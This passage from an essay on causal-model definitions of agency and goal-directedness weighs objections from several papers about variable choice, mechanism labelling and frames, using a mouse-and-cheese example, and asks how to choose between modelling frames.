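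They go too far when they say that the conclusion rests "entirely" on the choice of variables. We can model the firm and the ordinary rock each with two variables and one arrow between them, yet only the firm passes the tests.

They argue that we can describe any system as if it had a goal. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. This is a problem for methods that only observe behaviour, but the broken thermostat, like a working one, fails the adaptation rule whatever goal we imagine for it.

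The argument about adaptation is harder to answer. Abel and colleagues point out that a program that maps each input to an output is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but fixed if we consider that the same input always gives the same output. The commuter and the road sign raised the same difficulty for the adaptation rule.

MacDermott and colleagues object to labelling mechanisms by hand, and they give the example of another mouse. They say it has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, but they label none of its variables as mechanisms. The algorithms find an agent only in the version with labelled mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues call this arbitrary and define their own measure on ordinary causal graphs. The modeller then doesn't have to label mechanisms, but someone still has to choose the variables.

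A relative quantity isn't necessarily arbitrary, though. A train's speed may be 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to a passenger, but it isn't arbitrary, because anyone who knows how the passenger is moving can convert one figure into the other.

We can do something similar with the mouse. The full model, with its original settings, is enough to work out the labels in every smaller model, which is how we filled in the table. In physics we can convert in both directions, but here we can't convert back, because a model with only the choice and the position contains no information about the cheese. The mouse's frames are therefore less equal than those in physics, since the full model explains the labels in the others. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work, so they don't say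 how to convert between their frames.

### What the mouse really wants

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They criticise the measure by MacDermott and colleagues and a method for finding signs of goals inside neural networks, but not the adaptation rule. One of their main objections is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They argue that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

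But experiments could answer some of their questions, such as whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and which part it would go for if someone separated the cheese from its proteins. A modeller with variables for these things could change the relevant mechanisms and see which changes the mouse responds to. Experiments can't distinguish two candidate goals that always occur together, and there may be no end to the candidates. A utility label therefore means only that, of the variables in this model, the mouse acts for the sake of this one, and the mouse may want something further that the model leaves out.

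If we could find the goal inside the system, we might not need to choose a frame. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, the classifiers may have been the wrong kind. They also used only the networks' weights, while the method they criticise also uses activations (the values a network computes while running).

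They accept that these measures may be useful in practice, but want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather simulate agents in realistic environments and observe their behaviour without assuming that the agents have goals. This avoids labelling goals, but researchers still have to decide what to include in the simulation and what to record.

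*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that an outside observer can't be what makes something an agent. If we needed an external agent to define the difference between a system and its environment, we would need another agent to define the boundary of the first, and so on in an infinite regress.

The regress is a problem if drawing a boundary creates the agent, but not if a frame only selects which facts to describe. The mouse would change sides if the cheese moved, whether or not anyone had drawn a graph.

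### Choosing between frames

Even if every verdict is true in its own frame, we still need a reason to choose one frame over another. One practical reason is that we can only use a frame if we can carry out its interventions. A shop that sells thermometers can't change how the factory reads blueprints, so it can't test the model with all three variables.

This rules out some frames, but it rarely leaves only one, and it makes the labels depend on our equipment. In a computer simulation of the mouse, we can change everything, so all seven models are available. A laboratory that could change only the floor would conclude that the mouse was aiming for a position. After buying a device that moves the cheese, it would conclude that the mouse was aiming for cheese. That change seems like progress, which suggests that the new frame is better for some reason other than the equipment.

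We also have to decide which actions count as interventions, which was already a problem for total cholesterol. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, points out that existing causal frameworks give no guidance on which variables to choose or which physical changes count as interventions.

Another option is to prefer the frame that predicts the results of more interventions. This explains why the laboratory's second model is better, since it covers changes to both the floor and the cheese. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but leave open which principles are defensible.

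However, we can't always rank two frames by how well they predict. The model with the choice and the position predicts how the mouse responds to the floor, and the model with the position and the cheese predicts how its position responds to the cheese. Each predicts something the other doesn't. Where we can rank them, the more detailed frame ranks higher, so, as with the actor and the critic, we might never stop adding variables. Algorithm 2's labels don't improve the predictions either, because the mechanised graph already shows what the mouse responds to before the algorithm labels anything.

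We could also choose the frame that suits our question. A shop that wants to know whether its thermometers would change with a new scale needs only two variables, the thermometer and its correctness. An inspector who checks whether the factory builds what the designer drew needs the blueprint and the thermometer. If a batch of thermometers gives wrong readings and we want to know whether the designer or the factory made the mistake, we need all three variables.

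This works well when we already know what we want to find out about. It helps much less when we ask whether a trained network is pursuing anything at all, because that question doesn't tell us which variables to include. The best we can do may be to try many frames and give more weight to finding an agent than to finding none. If the procedure finds no agent in one frame, we have learned only that the system doesn't seem to act for the sake of anything in that frame, and another frame may still reveal an agent. An agent found in one frame is evidence about the system even if other frames show none, though we would still have to rule out mistakes like the ball in the bowl.
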